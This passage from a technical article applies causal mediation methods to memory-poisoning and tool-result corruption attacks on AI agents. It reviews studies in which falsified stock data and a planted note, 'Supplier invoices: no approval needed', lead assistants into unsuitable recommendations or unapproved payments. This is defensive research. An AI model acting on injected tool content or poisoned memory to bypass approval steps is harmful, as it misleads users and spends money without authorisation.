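| The user, task, model version and settings before the assistant read the page | C |
| Actions, results and failed sessions | Y, without silently dropping the sessions that went wrong |

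Developers may overlook the retrieval record, because a snapshot of the memory seems to contain everything. But a stored note can affect a session only if the agent retrieves it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, write the effect of a memory m on a request q as

U(m | q) = P(m is retrieved | q) × U_R(m | q),

where U_R is the difference the memory makes once it is in the context. Ordinary retrieval is deterministic, so for a given request and store it returns a memory either always or never. If it never returns the false note, the estimated effect is zero, exactly as for a harmless note. The company might then keep a note that will cause an unapproved payment as soon as somebody phrases a request differently.

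On two benchmarks of long conversations, this problem affected 54% and 67% of the memories that the questions required. Randomly adding and removing stored memories did little to help, since 52% of these edits left the retrieved text unchanged. Behnam and Wang instead reserve a few places in the context for memories drawn at random with known probabilities, and weight the outcomes accordingly. With 90 requests, two reserved places and 32 memories, each memory appears five or six times. The chance that a required memory scored higher than one that wasn't required rose from 0.54 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. The gain is modest, and using this method in a live payment system would mean occasionally showing the assistant a suspect note on purpose.

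### AgentDrift

Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, tried a simpler way of estimating the direct route from recorded runs, and also ran an experiment that can check the estimate. They replayed ten users' 23-step conversations with a financial adviser through seven models. At each step, the agent looked up ten stocks and recommended a shortlist. Each user had one clean session and one with falsified tool results, with the same user messages in both. The falsified results reversed the risk scores, so Tesla went from 5 (speculative) to 1 (defensive), and altered volatility and returns to match. They also included a high-risk fund disguised as a safe one and three misleading headlines.

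Each step started with a fresh context, so only the agent's memory carried over. The memory had four fields: the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent decisions. The model updated the first three by choosing from fixed lists. The software filled the fourth with the stocks the agent had just recommended.

The study's two main outcomes are violations and drift. A violation is a step at which at least one recommended stock is too risky for the user's stated tolerance. Drift measures how much the recommendations in the two sessions differ at the same step, with 70% of the weight on the ranking and 30% on which stocks appear. Under corruption, 65% to 93% of steps were violations, depending on the model, and a standard measure of ranking quality hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the reversed scores in about five of its 230 corrupted steps but still used the false figures.

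To estimate the direct route, Wu and colleagues selected the steps at which the clean and corrupted sessions held equal memory. Any drift there should come from the tools. They divided it by the drift over all steps:

direct share = mean drift at equal-memory steps / mean drift at all steps.

| Model | Steps with equal memory | Drift at those steps | Drift at all steps | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
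| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 0.273 | 0.301 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 0.251 | 0.267 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 0.417 | 0.399 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 0.411 | 0.402 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 0.389 | 0.384 | 1.01 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0.671 | 0.670 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 44% | 0.470 | 0.404 | 1.16 |

The paper reports a share of at least 0.98 for the proprietary models. The row for Mistral Large 3 must contain an error, because its drift was 0.470 at equal-memory steps and 0.438 at the rest, which can't average to 0.404. Weighting them by the number of steps gives an average of 0.452 and a share of 1.04. The figure for Ministral comes from only 15 steps.

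### Problems with the equal-memory estimate

"Equal" appears to cover only three of the four memory fields. The paper's measure of memory drift leaves out the fourth, recent decisions. One of its examples also describes the two memories as identical after a step in which the clean agent recommended four stocks and the corrupted agent recommended three others. The software would have just written those lists into memory. For Claude, the recommendations differed at 92% of the "equal" steps, so recent decisions must often have differed at the next step too.

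The missing field, which holds the agent's recent decisions, carries corruption. In one conversation, the corrupted agent saw that it had recently recommended two risky property and technology stocks, inferred that the user was accepting moderate risk, and raised the stored risk tolerance. So some of the drift at equal-memory steps may have come through memory.

Comparing all the fields would still leave a selection problem, because the corruption helps determine the steps at which memory stays equal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these steps may be unrepresentative. Suppose memory stays equal at half of the steps, where false tool results cause a drift of 0.4. At the other half, the tools have no effect but the altered memory causes a drift of 0.4. The estimator gives a direct share of 100%, although half the drift came through memory.

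Wu and colleagues defend the estimator by showing that the equal-memory steps are spread across the conversations and that drift at those steps is similar to drift elsewhere. The first point is useful, but the similarity in drift is not an independent check, because it is what makes the ratio close to 1.

Equal-memory steps are unevenly spread across users. User 3, whose memory never differed on the three fields, supplies 23 of Claude's 101 equal-memory steps and had the lowest drift of the ten users (0.307). Without User 3, Claude's drift averages 0.41 at equal-memory steps and 0.38 at the others. Corrupting the memory is unlikely to reduce drift, so the two groups of steps probably differ in some other way, unless the gap is due to chance. The direct share also differed from the main study's in a small pilot with retail products, where Claude's drift was 0.149 at equal-memory steps and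 0.219 overall, a share of 68%.

Random variation also pushes the ratio towards 1, because it adds drift to both the numerator and the denominator. Two clean sessions of the same conversation differed by 0.174 for Claude and 0.230 for GPT-5.2. If only half of Claude's drift above this baseline were direct, the estimator could still give (0.174 + 0.105) / 0.384, or 73%.

### Checking it against an experiment

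For Claude, Wu and colleagues also ran the two missing combinations, using a version of the memory swap. At every step, they gave the agent either memory from the clean session with corrupted tool results, or memory from the corrupted session with clean tool results.

| Tool results | Memory | Drift | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.174 | 78.3% |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.314 | 94.8% |
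| Clean | Corrupted | 0.186 | 83.0% |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.384 | 92.6% |

Drift with corrupted tools and clean memory was 0.314, well below the 0.389 at equal-memory steps. If the equal-memory steps were representative and free of corrupted memory, the two figures should be about the same. The recent-decisions field and the selection of steps could both contribute to the gap.

Wu and colleagues report that the tools produce 82% of the full drift and memory 49%, with an interaction of 0.384 − 0.314 − 0.186 = −0.116. This calculation treats drift between clean sessions as zero. If that drift is set to 0.174 instead, the interaction is +0.058, and the two routes reinforce each other rather than overlap. The tools alone then add 0.140 and memory alone adds 0.012, out of a total of 0.210. By this calculation, 94% of the memory-only figure is noise. Memory's share of the effect is 6% when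 measured by the pure indirect effect and 33% when measured by the total indirect effect.

These shares are rough. Drift is a distance between two runs, so a real change and random variation don't simply add up. The 0.174 baseline may also be too high, because it comes from whole repeated sessions in which the two memories could diverge by chance. A better baseline would be a rerun with clean tools and the clean session's memory loaded at each step. If that baseline were lower, we would attribute more of the 0.186 to memory. With ten users, the 95% interval for Claude's overall drift extends 0.023 either side of the estimate, so a difference of 0.012 can't be distinguished from zero.

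The three models that ran locally, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, showed no drift between clean repeats. Testing them would have given a much clearer answer, but the experiment covered only Claude.

Memory also influences the tool results. The market tool first lists the stocks closest to the risk tolerance stored in memory, and an agent that requests only a few stocks never sees the rest. A false risk tolerance can therefore change the recommendations by changing which stocks the tool returns. This effect belongs to the memory route, even though it reaches the agent through a tool result.

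### Why violations looked almost wholly direct

Corrupted tools with clean memory produced violations in 94.8% of steps, slightly more than the full attack. Wu and colleagues conclude that safety violations come mainly from the direct route, although clean sessions also had violations in 78.3% of steps, partly because many of the ten stocks were too risky for cautious users. The violation rate was 102% of the full attack's with only the tools corrupted, 90% with only memory corrupted, and 85% with no corruption.

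The increases over the clean rate are more informative. The tools alone add 16.5 percentage points, memory alone adds 4.7, and both together add 14.3. The direct route is still clearly larger, but the increase from memory is a third of the total effect. That increase is only about 11 steps out of 230, though, so it may be partly due to chance.

A list is in violation if it contains even one unsuitable stock, and the reversed scores label risky stocks as safe at every step. Once one of those stocks is on the list, memory's effect on the other places can't change the violation result. Drift, however, counts every change in the list's order, including small changes from memory and chance.

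Corrupted memory may have prevented some violations. If the stored risk tolerance has risen to "high", the market tool first lists stocks with a displayed risk of 5. When the scores are reversed, these are Procter & Gamble and Verizon, the two safest stocks. That could explain why the full attack caused slightly fewer violations than corrupted tools alone, although the difference is only five steps.

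Two other arguments in the paper are weaker. The first is that most violations occurred while memory was identical, because the measure of memory drift was only 17%. That measure averages over fields, and all three fields were equal at only 101 of Claude's 230 steps. About 213 steps had violations, so at most 47% of them could have occurred with equal memory. The second is a statistical test showing that the violation rate exceeds the memory drift rate. A single altered field could cause a violation at every step, so the comparison does not identify the route.

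The later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models and reports violation rates of up to 99%, compared with 93% in the earlier version. Its abstract states more firmly that the damage is "not memory-driven", because corrupting only the current turn still produces 95% of the violations. That percentage is hard to interpret without the clean rate, for the reason given earlier.

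The design also favoured the direct route. The tools returned the falsehood at every step, while the memory had room for only three levels of risk tolerance, seven goals, four constraints and five stock symbols. It could not have stored a sentence like "Supplier invoices: no approval needed".

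## Sensitivity analysis for hidden bias

For one model, Wu and colleagues could check an estimate from recorded runs against an experiment. An analyst who can't run an experiment can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden cause, or how large a measurement error, would have to be to overturn the conclusion. This can't show whether the hidden cause exists, but it gives the analyst a specific question to investigate, such as how much more often the assistant skips approval when a task is urgent.

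The examples below keep the variation in which the false note appears after 10% of clean pages and 80% of corrupted ones. In the logs, the pure direct effect (here, the direct effect) is 0.30 and the total indirect effect (the memory effect) is 0.42. A coin flip determined the page, so the only confounding to worry about is between the notes and the payment.

### Correlated errors

The method of Imai and colleagues starts from Baron and Kenny's three regression equations. Each equation leaves some variation unexplained. If a hidden cause affects both the notes and the payment, the unexplained parts of the first equation (for the notes) and the third (for payment, given the page and the notes) will be correlated. Call this correlation ρ. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The analyst instead tries a range of values and recalculates the indirect effect for each:

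indirect effect = a · (σ_T / σ_M) · {r − ρ · √[(1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²)]}

Here a is the page's effect on the notes, and σ_M and σ_T are the standard deviations of the unexplained parts of the first and second equations. We can calculate r, the correlation between those unexplained parts, from the logs. At ρ = 0 the formula gives the usual product ab, and the indirect effect is zero exactly when ρ = r.

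With equal numbers of clean and corrupted sessions, the supplier logs give a = 0.70 and r = 0.55. The indirect effect at ρ = 0 is 0.37 instead of 0.42, because the equations have no interaction term. A correlation of 0.55 would reduce it to zero. Imai and colleagues also express ρ in terms of the share of unexplained variance that the hidden cause accounts for. A hidden cause that accounted for 55% of the unexplained variance in both the notes and the payments could produce a correlation of 0.55. These figures are only illustrative, since both variables are yes-or-no and the method assumes linear equations. Another version of the method uses probit models for such data.

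In the Ku Klux Klan experiment, the estimated indirect effect of the news report through concern for public order was −0.51. It stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68. The students' political ideology, the suspected hidden cause, would probably make ρ positive, in which case correcting for it would make the estimate more negative.

Other results are much more fragile. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* examines whether migration explains how bushfires change the supply of doctors across Australia. Its estimated indirect effects cross zero at a ρ of about 0.10, and their confidence intervals already included zero.

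The data put no limit on ρ. Imai and colleagues prove that without an assumption about ρ, the indirect effect in this model could be any number. According to *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026), the method doesn't need normally distributed errors, but without them a correlation of zero no longer guarantees sequential ignorability.

### A worked example with urgency

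A correlation between errors is hard to picture. The bias formulas that VanderWeele published in 2010 describe the hidden cause itself. Let U = 1 if the company urgently needs the supplier's goods that week. Urgency might make the memory writer likelier to save the false rule and the assistant readier to pay. For each content m of the notes, the analyst has to specify two numbers:

gₘ = P(Y = 1 | X = 1, M = m, U = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 1, M = m, U = 0)

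hₘ = P(U = 1 | X = 0, M = m) − P(U = 1 | X = 1, M = m)

The first is how much urgency raises the payment rate when the page is corrupted and the notes are the same. The second is how much more common urgency is after a clean page than after a corrupted one, among sessions with the same notes. The error is then

estimated memory effect − true memory effect = Σₘ gₘ · hₘ · P(M = m | X = 0).

This follows from the expressions for the true effects in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016). The mediation formula uses payment rates from corrupted sessions, which reflect the mix of urgent and ordinary weeks in those sessions. The true average depends on the mix in clean sessions with the same notes.

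A coin flip chose the page, so urgency is equally common after both pages overall. But if urgency makes the writer save the false rule, most urgent sessions with a corrupted page have the false note, and the few corrupted sessions without it come mainly from ordinary weeks. Clean sessions without the note include many urgent weeks, so comparing sessions with the same notes creates a difference in urgency between the two pages.

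The formula becomes simpler if urgency raises the payment rate by the same amount g whatever the notes contain. Among corrupted sessions, let k be the share of urgent weeks in those with the false note minus the share in those without it. Then

true memory effect = 0.70 × (0.60 − g · k).

Corrupted pages leave the false note 70 percentage points more often than clean ones. The 0.60 is the difference in payment rates between corrupted sessions with and without the note, and g · k is the part of that difference due to urgency.

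| g and k | Memory effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 0.72 |

The memory effect reaches zero when g · k = 0.60, for example when both are about 0.77. This would take a very strong hidden cause. For example, urgent weeks could make up 90% of corrupted sessions with the false note and 10% of those without it, while the assistant ignored its notes and, with a corrupted page, paid without approval in 97.5% of urgent weeks and 22.5% of ordinary ones. The hurried employees in the earlier example had g = 0.40 and k = 0.625, which would leave a memory effect of about 0.25. The logs therefore give much stronger support for the claim that memory matters than for the figure of 0.42.

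Sampling error lowers the threshold a little. With 1,000 sessions for each version of the page, the 95% confidence interval for the memory effect is about 0.37 to 0.47, and the interval would include zero once g and k reached 0.73.

Analysts who don't want to assume a constant g can use a cruder limit from *MediPFN* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for mediation analysis. The size of the bias is at most the largest absolute value of gₘ times the largest absolute value of hₘ. Bias can remove an effect of 0.42 only if that product is at least 0.42, so at least one of the two values must reach about 0.65. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* describes a three-parameter method for a yes-or-no mediator and outcome. One parameter lets the hidden cause's association with the mediator differ in the treated group, which would suit a memory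 writer that works less thoroughly only when an urgent week and a corrupted page coincide.

### The mediational E-value

Smith and VanderWeele's mediational E-value summarises the required strength in one number. It works on the ratio scale:

E = RR + √[RR · (RR − 1)],

where RR is the estimated direct or indirect effect as a risk ratio above 1. For a risk ratio of 2, E = 2 + √2, or about 3.4.

The formula comes from Ding and VanderWeele's bounding factor, which combines two risk ratios:

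B = (R₁ · R₂) / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

For the memory effect, R₁ is how many times as often the assistant pays in urgent weeks as in other weeks, given a corrupted page and the same notes. R₂ is how many times as common a given level of urgency is after a clean page as after a corrupted one, with the same notes. A hidden cause with these ratios can make an estimated risk ratio (RR) at most B times too large. The E-value is the value of R₁ and R₂, when the two are equal, that makes B equal to RR.

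In the supplier example, the risk ratio for the memory effect is 0.78 / 0.36 = 2.17, so its E-value is 3.8. Hidden bias could explain away this effect only if both ratios exceeded 2.17 and the larger was at least 3.8. The risk ratio for the direct effect is 0.36 / 0.06 = 6, with an E-value of 11.5.

An E-value is the minimum strength a hidden cause would need to explain away an effect, but a cause of that strength may not be enough. It can't be enough for the memory effect, because explaining that effect away would require multiplying the payment rates by 2.17, and the rate with a corrupted page and a false note is already 0.90. Since that rate can rise only to 1, the rate without the note would have to rise by a factor of 2.5, which raises the required strength from 3.8 to 4.5.

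Ding and VanderWeele apply their method to genetic variants that raise the risk of lung cancer, partly by affecting how much people smoke. The direct effect was a ratio of 1.72, which gives an E-value of 2.83. Because B is never larger than either of its two ratios, a weak link can rule out an explanation altogether. If R₂ were at most 1.40, no hidden cause could remove an effect of 1.72. (The paper says that an R₁ of 11.47 would be enough, which contradicts its own formula.)

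Applied papers often describe R₂ loosely, as the association between the hidden cause and the mediator. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a German study of older workers, reports that among women a confounder with a risk ratio of about 1.92 for both the mediators and physical health could explain away the indirect effect, and that a weaker one could not. Ding and VanderWeele note that the association with the mediator is usually, but not always, at least as large as R₂, so it is only a guide to R₂.

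### What the data allow without the assumptions

Bounds give every value of the effect that is compatible with the data and the assumptions the analyst keeps, so they need not guess how strong a hidden cause is.

The most cautious analyst assumes only that the page was random. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) reviews bounds of this kind, which Sjölander derived in 2009. For a yes-or-no mediator, the average E[Y(1, M(0))] is at least the largest of zero and the two differences

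P(Y = 1, M = 0 | X = 1) − P(M = 1 | X = 0)

P(Y = 1, M = 1 | X = 1) − P(M = 0 | X = 0).

Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 gives a lower bound on the share of sessions without an unapproved payment, and so an upper bound on the average. In the variation, the average could be anything from 0 to 0.96. The memory effect could be anything from −0.18 to 0.78, a range too wide to be useful.

The same bounds are more informative in the original example, where a clean page never leaves a false note. The average is then at least 0.06, because 6% of corrupted sessions end in an unapproved payment with no false note present. The rate after clean pages is 0.02, so the direct effect is at least 0.04, however strongly a hidden cause affects both the notes and the payment.

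*Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) gives an example in which its bounds rule out a direct effect of zero, even though Ding and VanderWeele's formula sets a threshold of 2.13, which makes the effect look easy to explain away. An E-value can therefore make a finding look weaker than it is, so analysts should calculate these bounds as well.

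Other bounds keep every assumption except cross-world independence. If the payment rates for each page and note are free of confounding, then

Σₘ max{0, P(Y(1, m) = 1) + P(M(0) = m) − 1} ≤ E[Y(1, M(0))] ≤ Σₘ min{P(Y(1, m) = 1), P(M(0) = m)}.

In the variation, this gives the earlier range of 0.14 to 0.34 for the direct effect, and 0.38 to 0.58 for the memory effect. Confounding is a much more serious threat to this estimate than the disputed cross-world assumption, although philosophically minded critics have focused on the assumption. This isn't true of every application. In the medical application in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), dropping cross-world independence left wide bounds that included an indirect effect of zero. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) extends such bounds to two mediators in sequence, which would suit an agent that writes notes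 and later condenses them.

### Deciding what is plausible

Interpreting a threshold of 0.77 or 3.8 requires judging whether urgency could be that strong. A common approach uses the measured variables as a benchmark. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health*, a study of British children, left out each measured confounder in turn and recorded the change in the estimates. It then treated those changes as the plausible range of bias from a hidden confounder and subtracted them from the original estimates.

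The company could do the same with the department, the type of task and the model version. If leaving out any one of them changed the estimated memory effect by at most 0.05, a hidden cause would have to change it by more than eight times as much to remove an effect of 0.42. But this comparison assumes that hidden causes resemble recorded ones, and an important cause can be hard to log. Several modest hidden causes can also have a strong combined influence.

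*Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) identifies two quantities that need such calibration and can't be estimated from the data: how unevenly the hidden cause is distributed (k) and how much it affects the outcome (g). With agents, g can sometimes be measured by experiment. Even if the old sessions can't be recovered, the company can run a similar assistant with urgent and ordinary requests to measure g, though it would still have to guess k.

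### When the page changes the hidden cause

The methods based on ρ, g or the E-value cover only causes that precede the page. They don't apply to the trusted-supplier setting, which the assistant switches on because of the page. For such cases, VanderWeele and Chiba (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects*, use a different parameter:

γₘ = E[Y(1, m) | X = 1, M = m] − E[Y(1, m) | X = 0, M = m].

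It compares two groups of sessions that ended up with the same notes after different pages. The comparison is between the payment rates they would have if both groups had the corrupted page and those notes. In the paper's example, the treatment is a care programme for depression and the mediator is whether patients take their antidepressants. Patients who take the drugs without the programme's help may be healthier than those who take them with it. If so, they would do better even if both groups had the programme and took the drugs.

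When the page is random, the correction follows directly from the definition:

true memory effect = estimated memory effect + Σₘ γₘ · P(M = m | X = 0).

If γ is zero for sessions with the false note, the memory effect disappears when γ is −0.47 for sessions without it. That value would require assistants with no false note after a clean page to pay without approval in 77% of sessions if they saw the corrupted page, compared with 30% of the corrupted sessions that actually had no false note. The parameter covers any hidden cause, whether or not the page changes it, but a guess about its value is harder to defend because γ doesn't refer to a specific cause.

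*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* reports that the R package *mediation* implements the approach of Imai and colleagues, and that *CMAverse* implements VanderWeele's. Hidden confounding can also bias estimates of interventional effects, and *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* derives formulas for this bias.

### Misreading the notes

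Even without hidden causes, the analyst may be wrong about which notes contain the false rule. The next table shows how different errors change the estimates, assuming enough data that random variation is negligible.

| How the check for the false rule errs | Direct effect | Memory effect |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Misses 20% of false notes | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Flags 20% of harmless notes | 0.40 | 0.32 |
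| Misses all false notes, but only after clean pages | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Flags half of the harmless notes in sessions with an unapproved payment | 0.20 | 0.52 |

A keyword search that misses 20% of the false notes cuts the estimated memory effect by more than half. Among the corrupted sessions it marks as harmless, 44% contain the false rule. This raises the payment rate of the sessions marked harmless from 0.30 to 0.57, and the analysis wrongly attributes the increase to the page. The total effect stays at 0.72 because calculating it doesn't require reading the notes.

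Valeri (2012) shows in *Statistical Methods for Causal Mediation Analysis* that, without an interaction, this shift from the indirect to the direct effect generally occurs when the check's errors are unrelated to the page and the payment, the check is better than chance, and the page affects the notes in the same direction as the notes affect payment. Missed notes bias the estimates more when false notes are common, as they are after corrupted pages here, and false alarms bias them more when false notes are rare.

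If memory is protective, a check that misses some warnings moves the estimates of both effects closer to zero. Suppose the writer saves a warning after 80% of corrupted pages and never after clean ones, and the warning lowers the payment rate from 0.30 to 0.03. The true direct effect is 0.28 and the true memory effect is −0.22. If the check misses 20% of the warnings, the estimates are 0.16 and −0.10.

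Errors in classifying the notes can make memory look more important than it is if they depend on the page or the payment. A search for the blunt wording that corrupted pages produce may miss the cautious wording that follows another employee's mistake. The last row of the table describes hindsight, where a reviewer who knows that the assistant paid without approval may read the false rule into an ambiguous note. The person or model that classifies the notes should therefore not see what happened on Thursday.

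If people carefully label a random sample of notes, the company can estimate the check's sensitivity (the share of false notes it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless notes it leaves unflagged). When these don't depend on the page or the payment, the true share of false notes is

P(M = 1) = [P(flagged) + specificity − 1] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The keyword search flags 64% of corrupted sessions, and 0.64 / 0.80 recovers the true 80%. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) estimates the error rates without a labelled sample by using a variable related to the errors, which for notes might be their length. The method still requires sensitivity and specificity to sum to more than 1, and the simplest of its three versions doesn't allow an interaction between exposure and mediator.

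Measurement error also changes how strong confounding by urgency would have to be to account for the estimated effect. With the keyword search, the estimate of 0.19 would fall to zero at g and k of 0.58 instead of 0.77. An inaccurate check can therefore make a real memory effect look easy to attribute to urgency.

### An unreliable judge

The payment system records whether the assistant paid, but many other kinds of misbehaviour need a judgement, and researchers often leave it to a language model. If the judge detects a share s of real cases and raises false alarms in a share f of the others, the rate it reports is

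reported rate = f + (s − f) · true rate.

When s and f are the same in every run, all differences shrink by the same factor, so the balance between the routes is preserved. The balance changes when s and f depend on what the judge reads.

| Judge | Direct effect | Memory effect |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Detects 90%, with 5% false alarms | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| The same, but 15% false alarms if the page is corrupted | 0.32 | 0.32 |
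| Detects 90%, but only 60% if the notes contain the false rule, with 5% false alarms | 0.24 | 0.17 |

In the third row, the transcript includes the suspicious page, which makes the judge more likely to flag the assistant. In the last row, the judge sometimes treats the note "Supplier invoices: no approval needed" as real policy, so it fails to flag many of the payments that the note caused. Giving the judge only the assistant's actions and the company's actual policy would prevent much of this. People should also label a random sample from every combination of page and notes, because a single overall accuracy figure would hide how the judge's accuracy differs between them. With s and f estimated separately for each combination, the true rate in each is (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

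### Checks for experiments

A memory swap makes g, k and ρ unnecessary as long as the analyst controls the page and the notes and nothing else links the two sessions. The checks should test whether these conditions hold.

Suppose notes leak between runs, so that 10% of the runs that should have only clean-page notes also retrieve a corrupted run's notes, which contain the false rule at their usual rate. With a corrupted page on Thursday, the payment rate across all runs assigned clean-page notes rises from 0.36 to about 0.40, and the estimated memory effect falls from 0.42 to 0.38. To detect leaks, the company can put a different harmless code in each Monday session's notes and search Thursday's context for codes from other runs.

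The estimate may depend on how the analyst removed the false rule. The company can use notes from a clean run, delete the sentence from the corrupted notes, or replace it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If these methods give memory effects of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.43, the choice between them hardly matters. If a model rewrites the notes and the effect rises to 0.75, the model may have added a reminder to check with a manager, in which case the experiment measured the benefit of a warning.

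Scoring the same runs with a different model as a second judge tests whether the split depends on the judge. Disagreement concentrated in the runs with the false note suggests that it does. Agreement doesn't rule this out, since the note may mislead both models, so the company still needs some human labels from the runs with the false note.

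## How corruption spreads over many turns

The supplier example has so far ended on Thursday, but an assistant in daily use would keep working after the unapproved payment. The memory writer may record the payment as a precedent, and the employee may ask for the next invoice to be handled "the same way as last time". Either could lead to another unapproved payment, even after the company has corrected the page and deleted the original note.

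Xiao and colleagues describe this process with a graph that repeats every turn. In turn t, the user sends a message Qₜ, the assistant has the memory Mₜ, and it responds with Aₜ. The arrows are:

Qₜ, Mₜ → Aₜ

Qₜ, Mₜ, Aₜ → Mₜ₊₁

Aₜ → Qₜ₊₁

If an agent works without a user, the state of its environment, such as an invoice it has already marked as paid, takes the place of the message.

A false statement in one response can reach the next response by two paths, the one after that by six, and the response 12 turns later by 354,294. An analyst therefore has to group the paths, and for some groupings the effects can't be determined from any amount of data.

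### Effects along chosen paths

A path-specific effect is the effect of a cause along only the chosen paths. To define it, we let variables respond to the corrupted input along those paths and to the clean input along all others. The natural direct effect is the special case where the only chosen path is the arrow from input to outcome.

Consider three turns. In turn 1, the assistant reads the supplier's page (X). In turn 2, it handles a small invoice, and A = 1 if it skips approval. The memory writer then records what the assistant did (M), and the employee refers to it in the next request (Q). In turn 3, the assistant handles a large invoice, and Y = 1 if it skips approval again. Suppose the page affects the large invoice only through these two paths:

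X → A → M → Y

X → A → Q → Y

The company wants to know how much of the effect passes through memory alone. In potential outcomes, that is

E[Y(M(A(1)), Q(A(0)))] − E[Y(M(A(0)), Q(A(0)))].

The notes have to reflect what the assistant would do after a corrupted page, while the request reflects what it would do after a clean one.

Suppose the assistant skips approval for the small invoice in 50% of runs after a corrupted page and 30% after a clean one. It skips approval for the large invoice if either the notes or the request mentions an earlier unapproved payment. The total effect is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. In the mixed condition, the assistant skips approval in every run where A(1) or A(0) equals 1. That is 50% of runs if every run that skips approval after a clean page would also skip it after a corrupted page, and 80% if none would. The effect through memory alone could therefore be anywhere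 from 0.20 to 0.50.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls a variable like A a recanting witness, because it has to take one value on one path and a different value on another. A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen path leads to it from the cause and both a chosen and an unchosen path lead from it to the outcome. The paper proves that if such a variable exists, no combination of experiments that set variables to fixed values can identify the effect. If there is no such variable and there are no hidden common causes, those experiments are enough.

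In one example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines affect survival. Researchers can't identify AZT's effect with the antibiotics path switched off, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, which makes it a recanting witness. They can identify AZT's effect with the painkiller path switched off, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

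When an agent writes notes twice, a corrupted page can affect a payment directly, through the first notes alone, through the later notes alone, or through both. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows that for a graph of this shape, the usual assumptions identify the effect along the direct path and the effect through the later notes alone. For the two paths through the first notes, they identify only the sum of the effects. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) extends the analysis of the path through the later variable to cases where the earlier variable is hidden, such as a plan that the agent never logs.

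Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. Robins and colleagues get a similar result by giving each of those arrows its own copy of the cause and intervening on the copies. The company can therefore answer the memory question by treating the assistant's action, instead of the page, as the cause. It can give the memory writer a record of an unapproved payment and the employee a record of an approved one, and see what happens with the large invoice.

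### Drawing a whole memory history

An analyst with only logs can use the mediational g-formula from *Mediation analysis with time varying exposures and mediators* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2017), which extends interventional effects to inputs and mediators that change over time. These effects describe what would happen if each run got a complete memory history drawn at random from runs with the other version of the pages.

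For two sessions, let x₁ and x₂ be the pages the assistant sees and m₁ and m₂ its notes. Let l be whatever happens after the first notes and before the second page, such as the employee's reply. The memory history comes from runs with pages x′₁ and x′₂. Leaving out background variables, the average outcome is

Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, m₁, m₂, l] · P(l | x₁, m₁) · H(m₁, m₂),

where the sum is over m₁, m₂ and l, and

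H(m₁, m₂) = P(m₁ | x′₁) · Σₗ P(l | x′₁, m₁) · P(m₂ | x′₁, x′₂, m₁, l).

H is the probability of a memory history under the other pages. The reply l appears in H, where it helps produce the notes, and again outside H, where it affects the payment. The formula treats the two appearances as separate draws, as the simpler interventional formula did with the trusted-supplier setting.

In the three-turn example, this approach gives a definite value for the interventional effect through memory. Everything except the notes is kept as it would be after a clean page, so 30% of requests mention an unapproved payment. If the notes are drawn from the corrupted pool, 50% of them mention one too, and the assistant skips approval in 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of runs. If they are drawn from the clean pool, 30% of them mention one, and the assistant skips approval in 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of runs. The effect is therefore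 0.14, which is outside the range of 0.20 to 0.50 for the path-specific effect. In every ordinary run the notes match the request, but drawing the notes at random breaks this match, which also explains why the clean rate is 51% and not 30%.

The logs must now contain the shared causes of the page, the notes and the payment at every turn. The formula also restricts the order of the variables. According to *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (2022), the 2017 formula allows the other changing variables to come before or after the mediator, but not both. An agent's turn often has both, because the user's message arrives before the agent opens a page, and the agent acts between reading the page and writing its notes.

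The analyst also has to draw the memory history as a whole. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain why with an example about marriage, health and income. Suppose that poor health reduces income only if it lasts for years, and that some people have consistently poor health only if they are unmarried. If researchers drew each year's health separately, almost nobody would get a consistently poor history, and most of the effect would disappear. Similarly, if 20% of runs have the false note in all three sessions and the rest never have it, separate draws would put it in all three sessions in only 0.8% of runs.

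*Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) describes another version, which draws each mediator value given the history so far. This also preserves persistence, but each new memory can respond to events that the corrupted page caused in the same run, which changes what the effects mean.

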